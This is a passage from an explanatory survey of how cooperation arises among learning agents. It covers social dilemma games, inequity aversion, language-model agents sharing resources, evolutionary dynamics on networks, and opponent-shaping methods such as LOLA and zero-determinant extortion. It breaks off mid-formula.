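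In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, if A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y, A's average payoff is 1 − x + 4y − xy, and B's is the same with x and y exchanged. A change in either agent's probability has the same effect on the other's payoff gradient, so the learning dynamics have no rotating part. Both agents in effect climb the function −(x + y + xy), which is highest when neither cooperates. Gradient learners therefore reliably settle on mutual defection, the outcome with the lowest total payoff.

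Most games mix the two parts. If the firm's loss also includes 0.1x² and the inspector's 0.1y², both are also pulled back towards equilibrium. With steps of 0.1, they get 1.5 per cent closer to it at each step, but with steps of 0.5 they move 3 per cent further away, much as a thermostat that reacts too strongly makes the temperature swing. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a correction that cancels the rotation, and in the example it adds a pull straight towards the equilibrium. To compute it, an agent needs to know how its own parameters affect the other's slope, and independent learners don't have this information.

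Cycling among strategies is not always harmful. When Geng and colleagues let agents learn which of 100 strategies to use in a repeated donation game, the agents ended up cycling permanently among three of the strategies, and cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent throughout the cycle.

### Dilemmas that agents have to learn to play

In a payoff matrix, cooperating is a single move. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argue in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that in real situations, cooperation is a property of a whole policy, which an agent must learn. They introduced sequential social dilemmas, Markov games in which cooperative and defecting policies produce the payoffs of a social dilemma when played against each other.

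In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam. Neural-network agents learned to attack often when apples were scarce and seldom when they were plentiful. More patient agents attacked more, which seems to contradict what Geng and colleagues found. The results differ because defection is later punished in the repeated donation game, whereas an attack in Gathering gives the attacker time alone with the apples. Agents with larger networks also attacked more, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples.

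Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used two games for five agents that later studies adopted:

- In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, the chance of regrowth is 5 per cent with three or more apples nearby, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none. Agents have to leave some apples in every patch, although each apple is worth 1 to whoever takes it first.
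- In Cleanup, waste flows into a river, and apples stop growing in the orchard when the river is too dirty. Someone has to leave the orchard and clean, which earns nothing.

In both games, an agent can also fine another, which reduces the target's reward by 50 and its own by 1. Independent learners failed to find good outcomes for the group in either game.

### Guilt, envy and altruism

One remedy is to change what agents learn from. Hughes and colleagues borrowed a formula from economics in which an agent dislikes unequal rewards. For agent i among N agents:

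utility of i = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here r is an agent's reward, and the sums run over all other agents. The weight α measures envy, the dislike of having less than others, and β measures guilt, the dislike of having more.

In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt reduces the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 5 − 5β, which is less than 3 when β is above 0.4. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. With β = 0.5, cooperating is better only if the other agent cooperates more than two thirds of the time. Envy raises this threshold because it lowers the payoff for cooperating alone from 0 to −5α. With α = 1 and the same β, the threshold is about 92 per cent.

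Envy can help when agents are able to punish each other. In Harvest, one envious agent in a group of five made the apple harvest sustainable by fining the others for overharvesting, though the fines used up a large part of the group's gains. In Cleanup, fines did little to get agents to clean. Guilt worked better there, and in groups of five guilty agents, two came to clean regularly. Because agents receive rewards at different times, they compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, which suggests that the signal helps by warning agents early of long-term harm. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, however, so guilt worked only when most of the group felt it.

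Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine a concern for others' rewards with a concern for equality. For two agents with non-negative rewards:

utility = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a measures selfishness. At ρ = 1 the utility is a weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality. In the prisoner's dilemma with a = 0.3 and ρ = 1, cooperating alone gives a utility of 3.5, more than mutual cooperation, so an altruistic agent of this kind lets the other agent exploit it indefinitely. At ρ = 0.2, cooperating alone gives only 0.84, less than the 1 from mutual defection, while exploiting a cooperator gives about 0.01. Cooperation is then the better choice if the other agent cooperates more than about 5 per cent of the time.

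Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a hard version of Cleanup, in which half of all cleaning attempts failed. With the combined preference, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten trials, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents. When the agents were selfish, one of them did all the cleaning in every trial. In Harvest, the combined preference raised the pair's reward per step from 0.49 for selfish agents to 0.72, though that comparison used a single random seed. The selfish agents' rewards were slightly more equal because both overharvested to the same extent, so there was little inequality for inequity aversion alone to correct.

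### Language models that share a resource

Language-model agents usually have fixed weights while they play, so they do not learn from rewards as these equations describe, but they may still adapt to what they read in the prompt. Researchers often test this with GovSim, a simulation in which agents harvest from a common resource such as a lake. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, the lake holds up to 100 units, whatever remains after each round doubles up to that limit, and the resource collapses below 5 units. Five agents can each take 10 units per round indefinitely. If one takes 11 and nobody adjusts, the stock at the start of successive rounds is 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38, and it runs out in the sixth round.

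Most groups in the original GovSim study failed to preserve the resource, and results still vary widely among recent models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that, across eight models in one version of the game, the average number of rounds ranged from 2.8 for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 10.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model averaged fewer than two surviving agents. The rules also affect the outcome. In a similar game, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that four agents with equal power kept the common pool nearly full, while unequal power led to earlier and more frequent collapse.

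In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model draw electricity from a shared reserve that replenishes itself. Each agent was prompted to maintain its own supply and could not communicate with the others. GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve when demand was within its maximum renewal rate. When demand was 1.2 times that rate, they drained it and later suffered shortages. Selfish agents that planned optimally and valued each round 95% as much as the one before would have preserved it.

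Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the models to impatient optimisers. A simpler explanation also fits the average request, which was 1.21 times the maximum renewal rate. That is almost exactly what the agents needed, so they may not have been weighing the future at all. However, requests varied across model families, from 1.04 to 1.48 times the maximum renewal rate.

Language models can also cooperate when they would do better not to. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ended below 120, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each keeps 20 units for certain, while if nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. The group therefore does better by reaching the target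 only if p is above one half.

Four of the five models tested contributed roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even at zero risk, where contributions were wasted. Several correctly identified which choice paid more at a given risk but hardly changed their contributions. When the other five players followed fixed scripts that made contributing pointless, no model stopped completely. A target of 120 split among six players over ten rounds is exactly 2 per player per round, so a model can look cooperative just by dividing the target equally. Success among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that it would respond sensibly to other partners.

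The replicator equation may still describe which language models spread, because developers and users keep the models that earn more and drop the others. Huynh and colleagues simulated this selection with the payoffs from their games. In a population of six, which forms a single group, the model that contributed least won, because a player who contributes less than the rest of its group always earns more than they do. In a population of 30 with random groups, a model that contributed exactly its fair share won at moderate and high risk, so which model spreads also depends on how the models are grouped.

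### What the payoffs leave out

In all these games, a designer decided what an apple, a fine or a catastrophe is worth. The remedies add more such choices. Wei and colleagues, for instance, tuned a fairness setting separately for each game, and used 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. A setting that works for apples gives little guidance on how to weigh privacy against speed. Most of the experiments also involve two to six agents. In larger groups each agent has less effect on the outcome, and Geng and colleagues find that cooperation in their public goods game becomes unstable once groups exceed a certain size.

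Cooperation is also good by definition in these games, since the standard measure of success is the players' total reward. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some of the skills that support cooperation are close to those needed for coercion. The envious agent in Harvest, for example, keeps order with fines that take fifty times as much reward from the target as from the agent that imposes them, and the same fines could enforce a harmful arrangement.

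Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, try to train language models against harmful cooperation by changing the reward:

reward = payoff − λ₁ × exploitability − λ₂ × collusion − λ₃ × harm to outsiders

If each seller in the earlier price cartel bears half of the customers' loss of 10, with a weight of 1, the high price is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to each seller, and competing becomes the better choice. But someone must still decide which outsiders count and how much. Arumugam and colleagues set the weights separately for each game.

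The paper's training method also compares several attempts at the same game and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A penalty that is the same for every attempt has no effect on this comparison. For example, a penalty of 2 turns scores of 3 and 5 into 1 and 3, and the second attempt is still better by 2. The paper acknowledges this problem and says it calculates exploitability separately for each attempt. In the algorithm as printed, however, all attempts share the same penalties for collusion and harm to outsiders, so those two penalties have no effect on what the model learns.

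## Who interacts with whom: cooperation on networks

The replicator equation assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other, and under that assumption defectors take over. If agents instead meet only their neighbours in a network, cooperators may mostly meet other cooperators. Cooperation can then survive even among agents that have no memory and never retaliate.

### A block that defectors cannot break

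In 1992 the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a grid. Each player either always cooperates or always defects, and plays against all its neighbours in each round. Its square then goes to the highest scorer among the player and its neighbours.

Suppose each player has eight neighbours, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before, and defectors surround a three-by-three block of cooperators. The cooperator in the centre scores 8 × 3 = 24. The most successful defectors touch three cooperators and score 3 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 20. The other cooperators are all next to the centre, which outscores every defector, so none of them switches to defection. The block does not grow, because the surrounding defectors touch only the outer cooperators, who score at most 15.

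*Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) gives a more general version of this result. If mutual cooperation yields a payoff of 1, exploiting a cooperator yields T and everything else yields 0, defectors cannot invade a rectangular block of cooperators at least three squares wide, even when T is as high as 8/3.

A single defector among cooperators at first scores 40, much more than its eight neighbours, so they all copy it. One round later, it is surrounded by defectors and scores 8. Patterns on the grid can freeze or keep changing chaotically.

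### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

When players always copy the highest scorer, a tiny difference in payoff can decide the outcome. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) studies the opposite extreme, called weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly affect who gets copied. Each player plays the donation game, with benefit b and cost c, against each of its k neighbours. At each step, a random player gives up its strategy and copies a neighbour's, slightly favouring neighbours with higher payoffs. Biologists call this death–birth updating because in their version the player dies and a neighbour's offspring takes its place.

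In a large population, selection then favours cooperation if

b/c > k

To see why, consider a cooperator and a defector that are both next to the vacant place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Because strategies spread locally, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among these neighbours than the defector has, so it receives b more. But it loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its net advantage is b − ck. With b = 5 and c = 1, the advantage is 1 if everyone has four neighbours and −1 if everyone has six.

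"Favours" here means only that a lone cooperator's strategy is more likely to take over than it would be if payoffs had no effect. In a population of 100, that baseline chance is 1 per cent. When the game's weight in fitness is 0.01, the paper's approximation gives a chance of about 1.5 per cent with four neighbours and about 0.5 per cent with six, so most lone cooperators die out in both cases.

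The derivation assumes weak selection, many more players than neighbours per player, the same number of neighbours for everyone and no loops in the network. In simulations with 100 and 500 players, the rule also worked fairly well on grids and on networks with unequal numbers of neighbours, taking k as the average number of neighbours. A ratio above k was necessary there but not always sufficient.

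The result depends heavily on how players change strategy:

| Updating rule | What happens at each step | Selection favours cooperation if | Most neighbours allowed when b = 5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | A random player adopts a neighbour's strategy | b/c > k | 4 |
| Imitation | A random player keeps its own strategy or adopts a neighbour's, depending on payoffs | b/c > k + 2 | 2 |
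| Birth–death | A player chosen by payoff passes its strategy to a random neighbour | Never | None |

Under birth–death updating, a cooperator competes with a defector next to it. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help, but only the cooperator lowers its own payoff by helping.

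The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not form a donation game, because the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does. Ohtsuki and colleagues derive a more general formula for death–birth updating, under which these payoffs favour cooperation over defection only if each player has two neighbours. Yet the block on the grid survived with eight neighbours per player, because players there always copied the highest scorer. Whether a network promotes cooperation therefore depends on the updating rule.

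### Networks of any shape

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) extended the death–birth result to every network, including those with links of different strengths. The method traces a player's strategy back to the neighbour it was copied from, then to the player that neighbour had copied, and so on. This chain is a random walk through the network. If two players' walks soon meet, the players probably inherited the same strategy.

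Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average times that two walkers take to meet when they start at the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. If t₃ is larger than t₁, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

Two steps matter because players competing for the same vacant place are two steps apart. A cooperator must earn more on average than such a competitor, whose own neighbours are three steps from the cooperator.

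When each of N players has k neighbours, *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives these times as N − 1, N − 2 and N + N/k − 3. The threshold is then (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). With four neighbours, it is 5 for 32 players and about 4.3 for 100, and it approaches 4 as the population grows.

Strong ties between pairs make cooperation easier. Suppose each player in a large population has six neighbours, and plays and copies one of them w times as often as each of the others. Selection favours cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds (w + 5)²/(w² + 5). With equal ties this threshold is 6, so a ratio of 5 is too low. With w = 3 it drops to about 4.6, so a ratio of 5 is enough, although each player still has six neighbours. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) calls this quantity the "effective degree", or effective number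 of neighbours.

Other small changes to a network can have large effects. In a star, where everyone is linked only to a central hub, t₃ equals t₁ and no benefit is large enough to support cooperation. Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers the threshold to 2.5. Among 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, Allen and colleagues found that 71 per cent could support cooperation at some ratio, which was always above the average number of neighbours. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* reports that the threshold also falls if better-connected players change strategy less often than the others.

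### From relatives to robots

The rule b/c > k resembles an older one from biology. Hamilton's rule states that evolution can favour helping a relative if

r × b > c

where r is the relatedness between the two, for example one half for full siblings. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that 1/k takes the place of r in their rule. Four neighbours thus correspond to a relatedness of one quarter, although the players need not share any genes.

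*Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) applies Hamilton's rule to teams of robots. It replaces reproductive success with progress towards a goal, such as a point on a map, and relatedness with relative importance. If robot A's task has importance 1 and robot B's has importance 3, A's relatedness to B is 3, so A should sacrifice up to 3 units of progress for each unit B gains, while B should sacrifice at most a third of a unit for each unit A gains.

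Butler and Egerstedt measure progress with a control Lyapunov function, which is zero only at the goal and can be reduced from any other state by some available input. In their example, robots that come too close push each other apart. One robot's steering therefore does not immediately change how fast another approaches its goal, but it affects how that speed develops. They extend the function to include this second-order effect, so that costs and benefits have the same units.

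If every robot follows the rule and all influence is mutual, the team's total progress, weighted by importance, provably converges. The proof works because each robot's help to another appears once as a credit to the helper and once as a gain to the recipient, and the weights make the two cancel. Individual robots may still move away from their goals for a time. The theorem also assumes that each robot can always find an input that satisfies the rule, which might be impossible if two robots that repel each other have the same destination.

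In one simulation, two robots that had to swap places would have blocked each other, but the rule made them go around. When one had a lower importance, it backed up first. Another simulation had eight robots, one with an importance of 1,000,000, one with 1,000 and six with 1. The others made way for the most important robot.

The robots' relatedness depends on importance weights that someone assigns, whereas relatedness among relatives comes from descent. The paper takes these weights as given, and its theorem holds for any positive weights, so the theorem cannot show whether a particular choice is fair or sensible.

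### Agents that learn from rewards

Reinforcement learners neither copy their neighbours nor see what those neighbours earn. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, tested whether network structure affects them too. They trained 32 agents, each with its own neural network, on a prisoner's dilemma with b/c = 5. Each agent played neighbours drawn at random and saw only the opponent's last action. Training lasted 100,000 rounds on each of 300 networks, 100 of each type:

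- In the random networks, each pair of agents had a link with a fixed probability. Most runs ended in complete mutual defection when this probability exceeded 0.2, which corresponds to about six neighbours per agent.
- In the networks with hubs, newcomers preferred to link to well-connected agents. Mutual defection rose as each newcomer brought more links.
- The small-world networks started as rings with four neighbours per agent, after which the researchers rewired some links at random. Mutual defection never exceeded 60 per cent of interactions when the average path between two agents was longer than 3.5 links, but it could exceed 90 per cent when the path was shorter than 3.

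As in the imitation models, agents with fewer neighbours cooperated more, but the study used only one ratio of benefit to cost, so it does not confirm the rule b/c > k. The small-world results differ from the theory. For 32 players with four neighbours each, the exact threshold is 5, the same as the ratio in the experiment, so imitation would neither favour nor oppose cooperation. That threshold does not depend on path length. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster when paths are short. But rewiring also breaks up groups of mutual neighbours and gives agents unequal numbers of neighbours, so path length may not be the cause.

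Son and colleagues explain the effect of density through the discount factor γ. Against tit for tat, steady cooperation yields a higher payoff than defection when γ is above 0.2. An agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same strategy twice in a row, which they compare to a lower γ.

This explanation is incomplete, because an opponent sees an agent's last action even if it was against someone else. On the scale used in training, an agent that defects gains 0.1 now but loses 0.5 in the next game if the next opponent retaliates. With γ = 0.99, cooperating therefore gives a higher return if the next opponent retaliates more than about 20 per cent of the time, however many neighbours the agent has. More neighbours may instead make it harder for a learner to connect a punishment with its own earlier defection.

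Agents can also cooperate in a fully connected population if they choose their partners. In a second experiment, each agent chose opponents based on the opponents' recent actions, and mutual cooperation became common. When agents could also identify individual opponents but saw only their last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent. A defector then had to learn to exploit only one victim, while a popular cooperator had to learn to resist several defectors. When agents saw the last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation rose back above 50 per cent.

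When agents could not identify each other, longer histories helped defectors distinguish unconditional cooperators from agents that would retaliate, so cooperation took about twice as long to reach its peak.

### Language models on a network

Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, repeated an experiment in which people sustained cooperation on a ring when the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating (b/c) exceeded the number of neighbours (k). The researchers told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, to play as humans would. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the ratio or the number of neighbours. GPT-4 responded to both, but it cooperated more with randomly changing partners than with fixed neighbours, the opposite of what people did.

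*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) gave 50 agents running on Llama 3.2 3B different personalities and had them play a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent had about four neighbours in every network. Over 20 rounds, both agents cooperated on 48 per cent of links in a regular network, 46 per cent in a slightly rewired small-world network and 37 per cent in a heavily rewired one. Qiu argues that long-range links expose tight clusters of cooperators to exploitation. But the loss of clusters cannot explain why the regular network had the most cooperation, because it also had the least clustering, with a coefficient of 0.09 compared with 0.34 in the slightly rewired network and 0.14 in the heavily rewired one.

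In a network with hubs, giving the five best-connected agents a sociable personality raised mutual cooperation from 44 to 68 per cent, while giving them a commanding personality lowered it to 28 per cent. Part of this change comes from the hubs' own behaviour, since they play in many of the games.

The largest test had 625 agents on a grid and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared nine open-weight models with people who had played the same game on the same networks. Llama 4 came closest to the human results. The table shows how often players cooperated when their neighbours stayed the same and when the researchers reshuffled the links every round:

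| Network | People, fixed links | People, reshuffled links | Llama 4, fixed links | Llama 4, reshuffled links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 37% | 29% | 29% | 24% |
| Unequal numbers of neighbours | 41% | 32% | 31% | 36% |

Earlier theory, which *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* summarises, predicted that unequal numbers of neighbours would greatly increase cooperation under strong selection. With fixed links, cooperation differed little between the two networks for both people and Llama 4. Fixed neighbours increased cooperation among people on both networks, but among Llama 4 agents only on the grid. On the grid with fixed links, cooperation rates also varied less among individual agents than among people, with standard deviations of 7 and 17 percentage points. Cooperation differed widely among the nine models on the same grid, so the choice of model affected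 cooperation more than the choice between these two networks.

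## Agents that influence how others learn

Independent learners affect one another's learning but ignore this effect. An agent can instead treat another agent's policy as a state to steer, using its own behaviour as the control input. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the other agent could be a partner.

### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the total rewards they expect. An independent learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δ), where Δ is the step it expects the other agent to take next. If the other agent follows its own gradient with step size η, then

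Δ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

and for small steps

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δ) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The first agent can influence Δ, because what pays for the other agent depends on θ₁. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while holding ∂V₁/∂θ₂ fixed as Foerster and colleagues do, gives the direction of LOLA's update:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The first term is ordinary learning. The extra term multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the other agent's policy by how strongly the agent can cause that change.

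Suppose A and B play many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A cooperates with probability r if B cooperated in the last round, and never if B defected. B cooperates with probability y regardless of what happened before. A then cooperates in a share ry of all rounds, and the average payoffs are

A: 1 − ry + 4y − ry²

B: 1 − y + 4ry − ry²

Let r and y both start at 0.5. A's payoff changes with r at a rate of −(y + y²) = −0.75, so an independent learner would reciprocate less. But A's payoff rises with y at a rate of 4 − r − 2ry = 3, and raising r increases the gradient B follows at a rate of 4 − 2y = 3. With η = 0.2, the LOLA direction is −0.75 + 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.05. If A's step size is 0.1, LOLA raises r to 0.605, while independent learning would lower it to 0.425.

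If A keeps learning independently, B begins to cooperate less at the third step, and both soon defect. If A uses LOLA, r settles at about 0.41 and y at about 0.79, so B has learned to cooperate most of the time while A cooperates in only a third of rounds. A earns 3.58 a round and B earns 1.26.

Both agents do better when both use LOLA. In the original experiments, mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of −1 and mutual defection −2. Two independent learners averaged −1.98, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, usually by playing tit for tat. When a LOLA agent was paired with an independent learner, it averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54, which was unequal but better for both than mutual defection.

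An agent needs the other's parameters, reward function, learning rule and step size to compute the extra term. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that estimated the parameters from behaviour, using the Coin Game, in which an agent that takes a coin of the other's colour gains 1 point and the other loses 2. LOLA agents that had the other's actual parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, and those that estimated them did so about 60 per cent of the time.

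Two LOLA agents also assume the wrong learning rule when they meet, since each models the other as an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. The extra term in LOLA's update can also be nonzero at a stable fixed point, and it then pushes the agents away from that point.

### Teaching and extortion

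LOLA's extra term does not include agent B's welfare. It favours teaching B to cooperate because that raises A's payoff, and A gains most if B cooperates while A defects. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can shape the payoffs for its own gain without any learning. Their zero-determinant strategies let one player unilaterally enforce a linear relationship between both players' expected payoffs (*Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, 2026).

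In the example below, X uses such a strategy against Y. A player's surplus is its payoff minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection. The third column shows X's probability of cooperating next, with 1 subtracted if X has just cooperated.

| Last round (X, Y) | Probability that X cooperates next | Change in X's cooperation | X's surplus | Y's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 | −0.2 | 2 | 2 |
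| X cooperated, Y defected | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1 | 4 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 | −1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change in X's rate of cooperation is X's surplus minus twice Y's surplus, all divided by ten. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the rate cannot rise or fall forever. X's average surplus is therefore twice Y's, whatever Y does. If Y always cooperates, X earns 3.5 and Y earns 2.25. If Y always defects, both earn 1. Y does best by always cooperating, although X takes most of the gain.

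Extortion fails against a player who insists on equal shares. Tit for tat belongs to the same family of strategies but makes the two surpluses equal. When it meets the extortioner, both conditions can hold only if both surpluses are zero, so each player earns 1. Two extortioners also earn 1 each, while two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each.

Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied extortion in evolving populations in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (2013). In reasonably large populations, extortion helps cooperation get started but does not last. It persists in very small populations, and it also does well when two separate populations evolve against each other, where it benefits the one that changes more slowly. A fixed policy facing an agent that is still learning is an extreme case of this difference in speed.

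The victim must also notice that cooperating now will raise its later payoffs. *SODE* (2026) tests language models against zero-determinant strategies and reproduces some of Qwen3's reasoning. Qwen3 often treated its opponent's rate of cooperation as fixed. At a rate of 50 per cent, for instance, it calculated an expected payoff of 3 for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating, so it defected. A model that reasons this way is hard to extort, but it also cannot learn to cooperate from an opponent that plays tit for tat.

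### Shaping with less information

Later methods removed LOLA's requirements one by one. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) doesn't need the derivative of the other agent's learning step. It treats a long series of games as one larger game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next game and the score is its total reward. It finds by trial and error which policies lead the other agent to learn behavior that increases this total. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that M-FOS rediscovered zero-determinant extortion by itself.

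Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, does not need to simulate the other agent's learning. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average in that situation. The method replaces the agent's own advantage A₁ with

A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of its past advantages) × A₂

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage, γ the discount factor and β the strength of shaping. Suppose an action costs the agent 0.4 and benefits the other by 1, and βγ is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the action scores −0.4 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.6, so the agent learns to repeat it. If they add up to −2, it scores −1.4. The agent thus learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment, and in the repeated dilemma it behaved much like tit for tat.

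Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA relies on a similar product of advantages, and that their own extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. The second result is only partly desirable, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term vanishes there too. The method assumes that the other agent chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, and training requires the other agent's advantages.

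Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied Advantage Alignment to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Ordinary reinforcement learning made several open models greedy in three social dilemmas, although they had initially tended to cooperate. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated, punished greed and resisted exploitation. The method needs other agents' rewards only during training.

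*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduces COALA-PG, a method that doesn't need the other agents' policies or learning rules. Its agents have a memory that spans many games, so they can observe others learning. Independent learners usually update on a batch of parallel games, so one action can affect all the later games in the batch. COALA-PG includes all these effects when it assigns credit to the action.

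Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, drop the division between independent learners and agents that shape them. They trained small recurrent networks on 100-round dilemmas. Half the opponents were other learning agents, and half followed random fixed rules based on the previous round. The agents were never told which kind they faced, so they had to work it out during the game and adapt. This adaptation let opponents shape them much as if their weights were changing.

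The newest method, DUOS, learns the learning rule. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network that takes an agent's own payoffs and the actions in each match as input and determines how to change the agent's policy. Meta-training uses simulated opponents, but the deployed rule doesn't need access to an opponent's policy, rewards or learning rule. In the Coin Game, however, its output reduced to ordinary reinforcement learning, probably because the rule could only rescale an ordinary learning step.

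### When every agent shapes

Meulemans and colleagues offer an explanation of how cooperation can arise from extortion. An agent that understands learning will extort an independent learner. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other towards more cooperation, until both cooperate. In their experiments, this required a group that also included independent learners. Groups made up only of agents that understand learning never escaped mutual defection, because no agent could observe an independent learner responding to its actions.

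The same idea explains when LOLA works. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

Weis and colleagues similarly found that agents cooperated after training with varied opponents, but defected if they trained only with other learners or knew from the start whom they faced. In a separate test, new agents learned to extort a frozen one. Pairs of these extortioners then learned to cooperate, although some pairs trained with one of the two algorithms later went back to defecting.

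Lee and colleagues ran a tournament between agents that use different methods. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. SHAPER is related to M-FOS and uses only its own history.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward per round | Second agent's reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Independent learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| DUOS | Another DUOS agent | 2.93 | 2.93 |
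| DUOS | LOLA with estimated parameters | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| DUOS | M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| M-FOS | SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |

DUOS had the highest average, but its cooperation with copies of itself did not carry over to every other shaping agent. Among the six entrants based on LOLA, POLA, M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG, no agent averaged as much as 2 against another. The outcome was worse in Chicken, where drivers get 3 each if both swerve and nothing if both go straight. M-FOS and SHAPER had learned to go straight because independent learners give way, so against each other they earned 0.06 and 0.26.

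The independent learner that played against DUOS earned less than the reward of 1 it could have secured by always defecting. A fixed zero-determinant extortioner cannot push its opponent below that level, but DUOS can because it keeps changing its policy, first rewarding cooperation and then exploiting it. By the end, the learner cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16 per cent. When Lee and colleagues froze DUOS's policy after the first match, the learner cooperated only 14 per cent of the time. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a language-model agent also pushed its opponent's reward below the level of mutual defection.

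Cooperation through shaping also seems sensitive to details of training. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce Advantage Alignment's result in the repeated dilemma in any of six runs, nor could they reproduce COALA-PG's cooperation in mixed groups. They had to rebuild both experiments without the original code, so the failures may partly reflect differences in implementation.

### Seeing the game from the other side

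An agent can also include its partner's interests in its own estimates of value. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) do this without access to the partner's rewards. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to an action, then uses its own value estimates with the roles swapped to judge how good the result is for the partner:

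cooperative value = own value + α × own value with roles swapped

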